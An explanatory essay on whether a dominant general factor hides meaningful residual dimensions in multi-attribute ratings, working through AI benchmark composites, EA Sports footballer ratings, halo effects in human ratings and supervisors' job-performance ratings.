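# Does a dominant general factor hide dimensions that matter when AI systems are rated on many attributes?

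## What are a summary score, a general factor and a residual dimension?

Evaluators score AI systems on many attributes. An attribute is anything that receives its own score, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), a skill, or a single criterion in a marking scheme. Leaderboards and buyers often use a summary score, or composite, which is one number made by averaging or weighting the attribute scores. Schools, employers and statistical offices have long used such scores too, and most of the methods for judging them come from psychometrics, the statistics of mental tests. A single number seems most defensible when the attributes rise and fall together, and they usually do, since a system that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. People disagree about what remains once that shared tendency is removed, and whether anyone should act on it.

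Suppose two AI systems are scored on six attributes, three tests of coding and three of writing. The scores are in standard units, so 0 is the average of all the systems compared and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The first system scores (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the second (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Both average 0.5, but their profiles, or patterns of scores across the attributes, are opposite, and someone who needs code written would be wrong to treat them as equals.

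The tie arises because an average lets a high score on one attribute compensate for a low score on another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings, gives a more extreme example, in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, penalises uneven scores and gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. Real indices also give similar totals to countries with very different scores, though the cases are less extreme. On the Technology Achievement Index, Finland scores 74 overall and Japan 70, but Finland has 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan has 100 and 21.

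The choice of weights also affects rankings. Korea ranks fifth on that index with equal weights, and second with weights that experts set by comparing the indicators in pairs. The OECD warns that equal weights are not neutral, because a dimension with more indicators counts for more. If a suite has five coding tests and one writing test, weighting each test equally makes coding count five times as much as writing.

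### Correlation and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores move together. A correlation matrix gives the correlation between each pair of attributes. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) computed one for boys at an English preparatory school. He used their standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and a test of how well they could tell musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. The sample was small (33 boys took the pitch test, and the main correlation with schoolwork was based on 22 of them), but later psychologists found the same pattern of positive correlations in many other sets of mental tests.

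The second regularity in the matrix is that the ratios between correlations are roughly constant. Classics, English and mathematics each correlate about 1.3 times as strongly with French as with music, though the ratio for pitch is 1.6. One would expect constant ratios if a single unobserved variable lay behind all six measures, with some depending on it more than others. Psychologists now call such a variable a general factor. Nearly all the attributes relate to it positively, and it accounts for much of the correlation among them. An attribute's loading is the strength of its relation to a factor.

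Spearman also found the first case that the scheme did not fully explain. Two exercises in Latin correlated 0.66 with each other and two in French 0.71, while the average correlation across the two languages was 0.59. Dividing 0.59 by the square root of 0.66 × 0.71 gives 0.86, the correlation between what the Latin exercises had in common and what the French ones had in common. Spearman squared this to put the shared part at 74%, which left 26% to each language alone. That remainder is an early example of a residual dimension, a pattern that several attributes still share after one removes the general factor.

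One equation covers both findings. For each attribute,

score = a × general factor + b × narrower factor + unique part

where a and b are loadings. The unique part belongs to that attribute alone and includes measurement error. Statisticians call this a bifactor model when every attribute depends on the general factor and on one narrower factor independent of it. If scores and factors are all in standard units, the squared loadings are shares of the attribute's variance, so a² + b² plus the unique share comes to 1.

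Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted this model to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, with a general factor and a narrower factor for each of six benchmarks. They criticise the usual total score because, as the equation implies, it adds together general capability, structure specific to each benchmark and artefacts of the test, in proportions that nobody has measured.

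### Two blocks by construction

For the six attributes, suppose that across a large population of systems, any two coding tests correlate at 0.7, any two writing tests correlate at 0.7, and any coding test correlates at 0.5 with any writing test.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
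| W1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| W2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| W3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The loadings can be calculated from the matrix. A coding test and a writing test share only the general factor, so their correlation of 0.5 is the product of their general loadings. If both loadings equal a, then a² = 0.5. Two coding tests also share the coding factor, on which each has a loading of b, so their correlation of 0.7 equals a² + b², and b² = 0.2. Each attribute's variance is therefore 50% general, 20% shared only within its block, and 30% unique to it.

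Many analysts would instead start with principal component analysis, which makes no assumption about unobserved causes. It finds the weighted sum of the attributes that captures the most total variance (the first principal component), then the best weighted sum uncorrelated with that one, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it captures. Each attribute contributes 1 unit of variance, so the eigenvalues for six attributes add up to 6.

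The eigenvalues of this matrix can be calculated by hand. Equal weights on all six attributes give an eigenvalue equal to the sum of any row, 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3.9. Weights of equal size, positive on coding and negative on writing, give 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.9. The four remaining components are contrasts between attributes within a block, each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The first component therefore accounts for 3.9 of 6, or 65% of the variance, and the contrast between coding and writing accounts for 15%. Common rules for counting dimensions would discard that contrast, even though the matrix was built with separate coding and writing blocks.

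The first component is also the plain average, up to a constant. The two systems at the start have exactly the same score on it, so they differ only on the component that explains 15% of the variance.

### Why published percentages differ

Principal components and factors divide variance differently, though publications often give them the same name. A component is built from total variance, including what is unique to each attribute, whereas a factor is meant to account only for common variance, the part that attributes share. In the example, the first component's variance of 3.9 consists of 3.0 from the general factor, 0.6 from the two blocks and 0.3 of unique variance. Common variance is 0.7 for each attribute, or 4.2 in total.

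An analyst who does not specify the blocks beforehand gets yet another figure. Taking the unique 0.3 out of every eigenvalue leaves 3.6, 0.6 and four zeros, so an ordinary two-factor analysis (before any rotation of the factors) has a first factor with 3.6 of the 4.2. That factor has absorbed some of the block variance too. One matrix therefore supports all of these statements about dominance:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
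|---|---|---|
| General factor's share of total variance | 3.0 / 6 | 50% |
| First component's share of total variance | 3.9 / 6 | 65% |
| General factor's share of common variance | 3.0 / 4.2 | 71% |
| General factor's share of the variance in the average score | 3.0 / 3.9 | 77% |
| First unrotated factor's share of common variance | 3.6 / 4.2 | 86% |

The 71% figure is the explained common variance. Andersson and Luo (2022), in *Impact of Sampling Variability When Estimating the Explained Common Variance*, point out that this statistic is an estimate with sampling error, which earlier studies ignored when they compared it with a fixed cut-off.

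Published AI results mix these measures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). The first component accounts for 79.4% of total variance, and the first factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance. A share of common variance means little without the number of factors extracted. Zhu extracted three for this calculation; with only one, the share would be 100% by definition, because no other factor would account for any common variance.

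A first component is not always a general factor. Principal component analysis produces a first component from any data, even random numbers. In *Beyond Unidimensionality*, Sharma and Basnet (2026) analyzed expert ratings of professional footballers on 28 attributes and found that the first component explained 40.6% of total variance. Dribbling and ball control load strongly on it, but defensive attributes load weakly or even negatively, so it seems to reflect attacking skill more than all-round quality.

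The bifactor model fits the six-attribute matrix perfectly, but so do two other models. One has no general factor, just a coding ability and a writing ability that correlate 0.71 (0.5 divided by 0.7). In the other, a hierarchical model, a general ability affects the tests only through those two abilities. With more blocks, the models can differ in how well they fit, which is why Hardy and colleagues compared six structures. But a general factor is mainly a compact description of correlations. It may correspond to something in the systems, or several separate causes may happen to push the scores in the same direction.

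### Correlations across systems, outputs and raters

The sign of a correlation can depend on which cases are compared. Suppose three systems each write three answers, which are marked out of ten for accuracy and for brevity. The first system's answers get (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2), the second's (5, 7), (6, 6) and (7, 5), and the third's (8, 10), (9, 9) and (10, 8). The systems' average marks are (3, 3), (6, 6) and (9, 9), so accuracy and brevity correlate perfectly across systems. Within each system the correlation is −1, because the more accurate answers are longer. Across all nine answers it is 0.8. All three correlations are correct, but someone choosing a system needs the one across systems, while someone picking the best of several answers from one system needs the one within that system.

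Correlations between attributes can also come from the raters. If twenty people mark the same answer for accuracy and style, any correlation between the two marks reflects differences among the people. Some are lenient about everything, and some let an overall impression influence each mark, which is called the halo effect. The same can happen with AI judges, which are language models that score or compare outputs.

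Studies with similar headline results analyze data at different levels. Sharma and Basnet averaged each footballer's ratings over the seasons and correlated the attributes across 9,669 players. Hardy and colleagues correlated single test questions across more than 4,000 models. Zhu used whole benchmark scores, and the result also depended on what counted as one system. The first factor's share of common variance was 74.5% with one row for each reasoning setting and 90.2% with one row for each base model.

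The strength of a general factor also depends on who is in the sample. When researchers at Columbia University found an average correlation of only 0.09 among mental tests, Spearman mostly blamed a hurried procedure, but he also blamed the choice of subjects, who were university students. Students are already a selected group, and when people differ little in ability, there is little variation for a general factor to explain.

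### What "hidden" could mean

Saying that a general factor hides a residual dimension can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The residual may be noise. If so, the gap between the coding system and the writing system depends on which questions the tests happened to contain, and a fresh set would produce a different gap. Averaging is then appropriate because it cancels errors. Repeated measurement can show whether the residual is noise, but a single test for the number of dimensions may not. Zhu found that a standard counting rule kept only one factor for the twelve benchmarks. Yet several factors together predicted scores on a withheld benchmark better than one overall index did, at least with linear prediction methods, so the factors the rule dropped still carried some information.

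The residual could instead be stable but useless. For example, three of the six tests might be multiple-choice and three free-response, and some systems might reliably do better in one format. That pattern would recur at every retest, but it wouldn't matter to a buyer whose users never see a multiple-choice question.

The strongest claim is that the residual is stable and changes a decision. In the six-attribute population, the overall average correlates 0.90 with the coding average. If scores are normally distributed and two systems are drawn at random, the overall average still misleads a buyer who cares only about coding in about one pair out of seven, by ranking the weaker coder higher. A buyer who values coding and writing equally loses nothing by using the same average.

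## What did expert ratings of footballers show?

Sharma and Basnet wanted to know how much information an organisation loses when it reduces many ratings of a person to one. Footballers suit the question because EA Sports, which makes the *FIFA* video games, scores each professional out of 100 on dozens of attributes, from finishing to sliding tackles, and also publishes a single Overall Rating. Sharma and Basnet used 28 of these attributes for 9,669 outfield players (everyone except goalkeepers). They concluded that the ratings have a strong general factor, and that several other dimensions carry information a single index would lose. The data give good support for those other dimensions, less for the general factor, and very little for the idea that the lost information matters outside the game.

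### Four components in 28 attributes

The average correlation between two attributes is a modest 0.244. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently the sum of a set of attributes ranks people, is high at 0.879. Alpha can be high even when the average correlation is modest because it rises with the number of attributes. At an average correlation of 0.244, six standardised attributes would have an alpha of 0.66, and 28 would have 0.90.

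A high alpha does not show that there is only one dimension. If 14 attacking attributes correlated 0.507 with one another, 14 defensive attributes did the same, and the attacking attributes were uncorrelated with the defensive ones, there would be no general factor. The average correlation would still be 0.244 and alpha would still be 0.90.

The eigenvalues tell us more:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of total variance |
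|---|---|---|
| First | 11.37 | 40.6% |
| Second | 5.73 | 20.5% |
| Third | 2.76 | 9.9% |
| Fourth | 1.83 | 6.5% |
| Fifth | 0.77 | 2.8% |

Parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, keeps the first four components. Their eigenvalues are all well above 1.1, roughly the largest expected from random data with this many players and attributes. Together the four components explain 77% of the variance, and the first accounts for just over half of that 77%.

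The structure hardly changed when Sharma and Basnet resampled the players with replacement. They also removed the first component and used the next ten to sort the players into two groups. One group, of 4,335 players, was relatively strong in marking, tackling and interceptions, and the other, of 5,334, in finishing, shooting and crossing. When they repeated the sorting on 100 resamples, the groupings agreed almost perfectly, averaging 0.97 on an index where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. But the two groups overlap a good deal, with a silhouette score of only 0.25, where a score near 1 means the groups are well separated. Players seem to lie along a continuum from defensive to attacking.

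Resampling shows that another draw of players would give the same structure, but not that other raters would, because every resample contains the same raters' scores. *Archetypal Athletes* (2011) offers some evidence about other raters. It analysed 25 skills of 1,658 outfield players, using ratings that a community of contributors had compiled for a rival video game, *Pro Evolution Soccer*. It described each player as a mixture of four extreme types, one of which was an attacker with high scores on everything except defence, balance, heading and jumping. So the scores from a different group of raters also separated attacking from defensive skill. Naming a best player required a choice about how much each type should count. The paper gave the most weight to the attacking type, a choice it described as subjective, and Wayne Rooney came out ahead of Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo.

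### Is the first component general quality?

The first component was the average of all the attributes in the six-attribute example, but not for the footballers. Equal weights on the 28 attributes capture 1 + 27 × 0.244 = 7.59 of the 28 units of variance, or about 27%, while the first component captures 11.37, or 40.6%.

To gain that much, the component must weight the attributes very unevenly, with the standard deviation of its 28 weights at least 70% of their mean. That fits its strong loadings on attacking skills and its weak or negative loadings on defence. A high score therefore partly reflects being a good footballer and partly reflects being an attacker.

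The mix of positions could produce much of this. Suppose finishing and tackling both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3 among forwards, and the same is true among defenders. Forwards average one unit above the midpoint on finishing and one below on tackling, and defenders the reverse. If an analyst pools equal numbers of each, the covariance is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and each variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The pooled correlation is therefore −0.35, even though better finishers tend to be better tacklers within each position.

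Pooling players from different positions could hide a general factor by making attack and defence look opposed, even when the better players in each position are better at both. It could also inflate the first component, because attackers outscore defenders on many related skills, and that difference adds variance even if all players are equally good for their position.

Analysing each position separately would help to settle this, but the public database of EA's ratings makes it inconvenient. None of the 42 columns in OpenML's copy of the ratings table (OpenML, 2019) gives a player's position. Pelechrinis and Winston (2018), in *A Skellam Regression Model for Evaluating Soccer Positions*, used the same database but collected the positions from a website that publishes EA's ratings.

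*A Gaussian mixture clustering model for characterizing football players* (Soto-Valero, 2017) analysed 7,705 players from this database, including goalkeepers. The first component accounted for 45.2% of the variance and the second for 15.9%. Clustering the players on the components produced four groups, which matched defenders, midfielders, forwards and goalkeepers. Goalkeepers score low on nearly every outfield skill, so including them makes those skills correlate more strongly and probably raises the first component's share. The comparison with analyses that exclude goalkeepers is imperfect, because this one used 40 attributes, including age, height and five goalkeeping skills.

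O'Donnell and Overstall (2026), in *Clustering professional football players using Gaussian mixture models*, used match statistics instead of ratings, with 123 statistics for 314 outfield players in the 2024–25 English Premier League. The first component, mostly chance creation, explained 26.0% of the variance, and the second, mostly passing volume, explained 24.0%, so neither dominated. They needed eight components to reach 75% of the variance for all players, eight for defenders alone, and nine each for midfielders and forwards. If position were the only thing that separated players, each position should have needed fewer components than the full group. However, most of the statistics were season totals, which also depend on minutes played.

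EA's procedure may add to the correlations among its ratings. According to VideoGamer's *This is how player ratings are created in FIFA 17*, about 9,000 reviewers, most of them season-ticket holders, send in assessments, which 300 editors turn into attribute scores. A player's league caps ability scores, but not physical ones such as speed. TechRadar's *This is how FIFA 17 player ratings are decided* adds that obscure players start at a base level for their league, which EA adjusts as it learns more about them. Both practices push a player's technical scores up or down together.

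Knowing a player's position may also affect the scores reviewers give. In The Conversation's *How the Fifa20 video game reproduces the racial stereotypes embedded within football*, an EA spokesperson called position "crucial when determining a player's final attributes". If reviewers expect centre-backs to finish badly and mark them down, part of the gap between attackers and defenders comes from that expectation. These accounts describe older editions, but EA's current ratings combine match data with football expertise, according to EA Sports' *Top 27 men's and women's ratings* (2026), so their structure may differ somewhat.

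### How EA builds the Overall Rating

To measure what a single number loses, Sharma and Basnet predicted each player's Overall Rating from the attributes:

| Predictor | Share of variance in the Overall Rating explained |
|---|---|
| First component alone | 26–30% |
| All 28 attributes, ridge regression | 81% |
| All 28 attributes, random forest | 95% |

Ridge regression is a linear model that shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can apply different rules to different kinds of player.

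The gap between 30% and 81% is weaker evidence against using a single number than it appears, because EA calculates the Overall Rating from the attributes. The test therefore mainly measures how well each model recovers EA's formula. Sharma and Basnet acknowledge this, say the comparison is not causal, and treat the random forest's 95% only as an upper limit on the information a model could recover.

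Every position has its own formula, as an EA developer explained in GamesRadar+'s *FIFA 08 360/PS3 developer blog #5*. Goal's *FIFA player ratings explained* works through the one for centre-backs, using Virgil van Dijk's scores in *FIFA 20*:

| Attribute | Weight | Van Dijk's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive awareness | 0.15 | 91 | 13.65 |
| Standing tackle | 0.15 | 92 | 13.80 |
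| Sliding tackle | 0.15 | 86 | 12.90 |
| Heading accuracy | 0.10 | 86 | 8.60 |
| Strength | 0.10 | 92 | 9.20 |
| Aggression | 0.08 | 82 | 6.56 |
| Interceptions | 0.08 | 90 | 7.20 |
| Short passing | 0.05 | 79 | 3.95 |
| Ball control | 0.05 | 76 | 3.80 |
| Reactions | 0.05 | 88 | 4.40 |
| Jumping | 0.04 | 90 | 3.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 87.66 |

The total rounds to 88, and EA adds 2 points for Van Dijk's international reputation, which gives 90. Finishing, dribbling and sprint speed have no weight. EA also sometimes overrides the formula. According to VideoGamer, Michael Mueller-Moehring, who ran the ratings, told ESPN that EA raised Thomas Müller's score because his attributes produced one that was obviously too low.

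This formula explains most of the pattern in the prediction test. The first component mainly measures attacking skill, while 45% of a centre-back's rating comes from defensive awareness and tackling. An excellent centre-back can therefore have a high Overall Rating and a low score on the first component. Ridge regression does better because it can weight defensive attributes positively. But it must give finishing the same weight for every player, even though finishing counts towards a striker's rating and not a centre-back's. A random forest does better still, probably because it can identify defenders by their high tackling scores and apply different rules to them.

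The Overall Rating is also a summary score, so the test compares two ways of reducing the attributes to one number. It shows that the first component is a poor substitute for a formula that takes account of position, but not that every summary score would lose as much. An average of the attributes relevant to each position might lose little, since EA computes something close to that.

Sharma and Basnet also report a mean Overall Rating of 64.3 for their defensive group and 69.0 for their attacking group, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, and suggest that EA's system favours attacking contributions. Soto-Valero, however, found no significant difference in mean Overall Rating among defenders, midfielders, forwards and goalkeepers. Both results could be right, because Sharma and Basnet grouped players by residual patterns, not playing position. But that also makes the gap between their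 groups weak evidence that EA undervalues defenders.

The paper suggests that an organisation can cut 25–30 attributes to 8–12 and keep 75–85% of predictive accuracy if the first component of its ratings explains about 40% of the variance. It reports no experiment that cut the list and measured the accuracy that remained. The result would also depend on the job. Eleven attributes reproduce the weighted sum for a centre-back exactly, but a striker would need a different list, and one short list for everyone would have to serve both. The 40% threshold is also hard to apply to other organisations, because the first component's share changes with the people and attributes included.

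### Match results and transfer fees

Match results are a fairer test of the Overall Rating because EA does not calculate them, and the rating does help to predict them. Matano, Richardson and colleagues (2018), in *Augmenting Adjusted Plus-Minus in Soccer with FIFA Ratings*, tested this on three Premier League seasons. A model based on the two teams' ratings predicted results better than one that used only home advantage. The study also compared the ratings with adjusted plus-minus, which credits players with the goal difference while they are on the pitch, after allowing for teammates and opponents. Adjusted plus-minus predicted better than the ratings in two of the three seasons, and a combination of both did best. The ratings were most useful early in the season, when there were few results to learn from, and by February adjusted plus-minus was predicting better.

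That is reasonable evidence that the ratings contain real information about players. But it is not evidence about the residual dimensions, because Matano and colleagues used only the Overall Rating, to keep the model simple. The review *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024) describes other attempts to forecast matches from the game's player ratings, including one for the Spanish league.

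Pelechrinis and Winston came closer to testing a profile. They modelled the goal difference in 21,374 matches from 11 European leagues, using the average Overall Rating of each team's defence, midfield and attack, plus the goalkeeper's. If the home team's defence is one point better relative to its opponent's, the model predicts about 2% more home goals and 3% fewer away goals. For attack, both figures are about 1%.

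A team's average rating in defence seems to matter more than its average in attack, but defence also has more players. In a team with four defenders and two attackers, improving one defender by a point raises the defensive average by a quarter of a point, while doing the same for one attacker raises the attacking average by half a point. Either change adds about 0.5% to the home team's expected goals. Improving the defender reduces the away team's goals by about 0.75%, compared with 0.5% for the attacker, but the published coefficients are rounded, so small differences mean little. A point of Overall Rating therefore has roughly the same effect in defence as in attack, which suggests that EA's separate formulas put the positions on a similar scale. Ranking players by the first component would put attackers above defenders, which the match results don't support.

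Market values are not a fully independent test of the ratings. *Prediction of Football Player Value using Bayesian Ensemble Approach* (2022) used EA's attributes to predict players' market values, which are estimates rather than prices that clubs paid. Pelechrinis and Winston found signs that the market undervalues defenders relative to goalkeepers, but they took their market values from the same website as the ratings.

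Actual transfer fees avoid that problem. *Optimising football transfer strategy under budget constraints* (2026) modelled fees and found that they are determined differently for each position, and that similar players sell for different amounts depending on the leagues of the buying and selling clubs. The difference between positions is a reason to compare players with others in the same position, but it doesn't show whether EA's residual dimensions would improve a club's estimate of a fee.

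Designers can also build a summary score around an outcome from the start. *On the Development of a Soccer Player Performance Rating System* describes the EA Sports Player Performance Index, a separate system for the top two English divisions that gives players in every position one score based on their contributions to winning performances.

Sharma and Basnet have therefore shown that EA's ratings contain stable residual structure, but not that this structure helps predict any outcome outside the ratings. The public database already has starting line-ups, results and all 28 attributes, which are most of what a direct test would need. Researchers could predict match results from the Overall Ratings alone, then add the residual dimensions and check whether predictions improve for matches the model has not seen.

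## Why do ratings of different attributes correlate?

EA's reviewers may give a footballer high scores on many attributes because the player is good at all of them, or because of the way the reviewers rate. The same two explanations are possible whenever people rate something. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, describe five ways two ratings can come to correlate. Their examples are mostly about personality, but they expect all five to apply wherever people make judgments in ordinary language, including when supervisors rate employees.

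### Five sources of correlation

Two attributes may correlate because something in the person causes both. For example, a brain injury can cause headaches and dizziness, so ratings of the two symptoms correlate. If the injury is the only reason they correlate, the correlation should disappear when we look only at people with the injury, or only at people without it.

One attribute may instead cause the other. Someone who often gets into fights may lose jobs because of it. If so, changes in fighting should precede and predict changes in employment. Some psychologists think that mental abilities help one another develop, which would explain Spearman's pattern of positive correlations among mental tests without a single cause.

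Words can also overlap in meaning. "Punctual" and "reliable" both describe whether a person tends to arrive on time, but "reliable" also covers things like returning what one borrows. Researchers can detect overlap by asking people how similar the words are, without asking them to rate anyone. D'Andrade did this in 1965, and the similarity ratings almost perfectly predicted the results of factor analyses of personality ratings.

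Halo can also make ratings correlate, because raters who like someone tend to score that person well on anything desirable. The effect is larger when the words are more flattering or insulting. If "joyful" loads 0.6 on liking and "jealous" loads −0.5, liking produces a correlation of 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.30 between the two ratings, even if joy and jealousy are unrelated in the people being rated. More neutral wording weakens the effect. When Bäckström and Björklund (2016) rephrased personality questions in less evaluative terms, the general factor's share of the variance in the total score fell from 53% to 27%.

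Finally, some raters agree with almost any statement. This habit raises their scores for both "joyful" and "jealous", which increases the correlation between the two, whereas liking the person being rated decreases it. Researchers can detect the habit by including opposites in a questionnaire, since a rater who agrees that someone is both talkative and quiet is probably not describing the person.

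These sources can all operate at once, and Leising and colleagues expect most correlations between ratings to come from a mixture of them. Objective tests avoid the problems of word meaning, liking and response style, because no rater's opinion enters the score. But correlations between test scores still don't show whether the attributes share a cause or affect one another.

### Halo since Thorndike

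The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1920 in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after studying an organisation's ratings of its members on several qualities. He concluded that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues quote this remark in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* as an early example of a criticism that continues today. In 1957, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum found a general factor of evaluation, running from good to bad, in ratings of many kinds of objects. Leising and colleagues think this factor is basically the same as liking a person.

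They also separate several forms of halo. A rater may be generous to everyone or may like one particular person, and some people make a good impression on nearly everybody. The liking may also come from one of the attributes under study. For example, a symmetrical face may make someone seem attractive, and raters who find that person attractive then also give high marks for intelligence.

A high correlation between ratings does not prove halo. Suppose a supervisor's ratings of planning and communication correlate at 0.6. If the two skills also correlate at 0.6 among the employees, the ratings could be perfectly accurate. If the skills correlate at only 0.2, something else has added 0.4, but that could be overlap in what the two words mean. A low correlation doesn't rule halo out either. If two skills correlate at −0.3 and halo adds 0.3, their ratings will be uncorrelated.

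Better evidence comes from words that differ in content but are equally flattering. Pettersson and colleagues (2012) asked people to describe themselves using 30 sets of four words, such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". "Assertive" and "overbearing" describe similar behaviour, but the first is more flattering. The same is true of "modest" and "submissive". The general factor grouped words by how flattering they were, even when they described opposite behaviour. This is hard to explain as a real trait, because a general factor of behaviour should have grouped "assertive" with "overbearing".

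Experiments can also change raters' attitudes without changing the behaviour they see. Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) showed participants videos of other people doing a task and told them that the people in the videos had already watched and rated them. Participants who believed they had received harsh ratings gave harsh ratings in return. The experiment did not test whether correlations among attributes rose, but they would be expected to rise if only some raters came to dislike the people they were rating.

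Removing halo after the ratings are collected is harder. Researchers have tried to measure how favourably raters answer questions in general and then subtract that tendency from the scores. In several studies, this made different raters agree less about the same person. One explanation is that some people make a better impression on everyone, so the correction removed part of what the raters agreed on.

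### What a second rater adds

If at least two people rate each person, an analyst can separate what raters agree on from what belongs to one rater. A simple model of a single score is

rating = person's general standing + person's strength on this attribute + rater's leniency + rater's impression of this person + remainder

Suppose the five parts are independent and account for 30%, 5%, 20%, 30% and 15% of the variance, and that each person has a different pair of raters. The correlations then follow by adding up the parts that two scores share:

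| Scores compared | Shared parts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, two attributes | General standing, leniency, impression | 0.80 |
| Two raters, two attributes | General standing | 0.30 |
| Two raters, one attribute | General standing, attribute | 0.35 |

With one rater per person, an analyst would see only the 0.80 correlation and might conclude that the attributes were nearly the same thing. Adding a second rater shows that 0.50 of that correlation depends on who did the rating. The small gap between 0.30 and 0.35 reflects the raters' agreement about the particular attribute, so it is the evidence that the attribute adds information beyond what it shares with the others.

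Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012) compared correlations between personality traits rated by the same person and by different people, using 45 samples that included both self-ratings and ratings by acquaintances. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.16 when they came from the same acquaintance, 0.04 when they came from two acquaintances, and 0.03 when one came from an acquaintance and the other from the person being rated. Roughly three-quarters of an already small correlation therefore depended on having a single rater.

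A correlation that survives this test may still not reflect the person's behaviour. Two raters can agree that a popular colleague is punctual and reliable because both like the colleague, or because the words mean nearly the same thing. As Leising and colleagues point out, averaging many raters doesn't help. It cancels the raters' individual quirks but not any liking they share, so the average can be highly reliable and still mostly measure popularity.

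### What supervisors' ratings contain

Psychologists have argued about this longest over ratings of job performance. In *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) tried to separate real influences from error by comparing correlations within and between raters. They concluded that a general factor remained after they allowed for halo. An earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies by Viswesvaran and colleagues (1996) found that two supervisors' overall ratings of the same employee correlated at only 0.52.

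Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues estimated the separate parts directly in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. One of their samples came from a British manufacturer, where 244 supervisors rated 392 managers, with about two supervisors for each manager. The rating form covered four performance dimensions, with about 16 questions on each.

| Score | General standing | All rater effects |
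|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 28.8% | 69.7% |
| One dimension, averaged over raters | 44.1% | 53.6% |
| Overall score | 49.7% | 49.9% |

The four dimensions themselves accounted for at most 1.1% of the variance, so a manager's score on one dimension added almost no information about that dimension beyond the manager's general standing. Lack of training does not fully explain this result, because the raters had received training in both the system and the use of the scale.

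A second sample, of 342 managers from several industries, had 24 dimensions grouped into five broad categories. The broad categories accounted for 6–8% of the variance and the narrower dimensions for another 2–3%, still far less than the general factor or the raters. The studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found dimension effects of 6–11% and rater effects of 25–62%, but each study left out or merged part of the design, so variance from one source could have been counted under another.

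The reason the dimension effects are so small is uncertain. Jackson and colleagues suggest that busy supervisors may give similar ratings on every dimension, or that the dimensions may not match what supervisors can judge. Supervisors may also need to see someone more often before they can tell one skill from another. Or the managers being rated may differ mainly in overall quality, in which case the small dimension effects are accurate.

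Psychologists also disagree about whether all the rater variance is error. Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued that two supervisors may see the same employee in different settings, such as working with clients and managing logistics, and that the employee may really perform differently in each. No one knows how common this is. For a rough estimate, Jackson and colleagues used a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates in several exercises. Differences between exercises account for 34–38% of the variance in those ratings. If 38% of the rater variance in the manufacturing sample also reflects real differences in performance, the reliability of the overall score rises from 0.50 to about 0.50 + 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.69. This is still below the usual standard, and the large increase depends on the analogy with assessment centres.

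When Jackson and colleagues analysed ratings of the same managers by senior managers, colleagues, subordinates and others, about a quarter of the variance in dimension scores reflected how a manager stood with a particular group. The performance dimensions again accounted for less than 1.3%. The ratings therefore contained stable information beyond a manager's general standing, but it was about which group was judging the manager, and an analysis of the dimensions alone would have missed it.

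This makes the four components in the footballer ratings harder to interpret. EA publishes only a final score for each attribute, not the individual reviewers' scores, so outsiders can't run the same check. But halo alone is a poor explanation for the four components. A reviewer's general liking for a player should raise the player's finishing and tackling scores together, whereas the ratings clearly distinguish attackers from defenders.

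### The dispute over dominant general factors

Ree, Carretta and Teachout (2015), in *Pervasiveness of Dominant General Factors in Organizational Measurement*, argued that results like those for supervisors are normal. They called a general factor dominant if it is the largest source of reliable variance and influences every measure of the construct. In their examples, from ability testing and many other areas, general factors accounted for between 38% and 92% of the variance. They warned that researchers make mistakes when they treat the narrower dimensions as distinct and uncorrelated.

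The argument extends a view Ree and colleagues had long held, that tests of narrow abilities add little to a prediction once the general factor of intelligence, *g*, is known. Two of their papers from the 1990s, on training success and job performance, have titles ending in *Not Much More Than g*.

In a later paper, *The Observation of Incremental Validity Does Not Always Mean Unique Contribution to Prediction*, Ree and Carretta (2011) warn against misreading incremental validity, the improvement in prediction from adding another measure. Suppose two tests each have a loading of 0.7 on general ability and share nothing else, and general ability correlates 0.5 with success in training. Either test alone explains 12% of the variance in success, and both together explain 16%. The second test improves prediction only by making the estimate of general ability more accurate, not by measuring a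 narrow ability.

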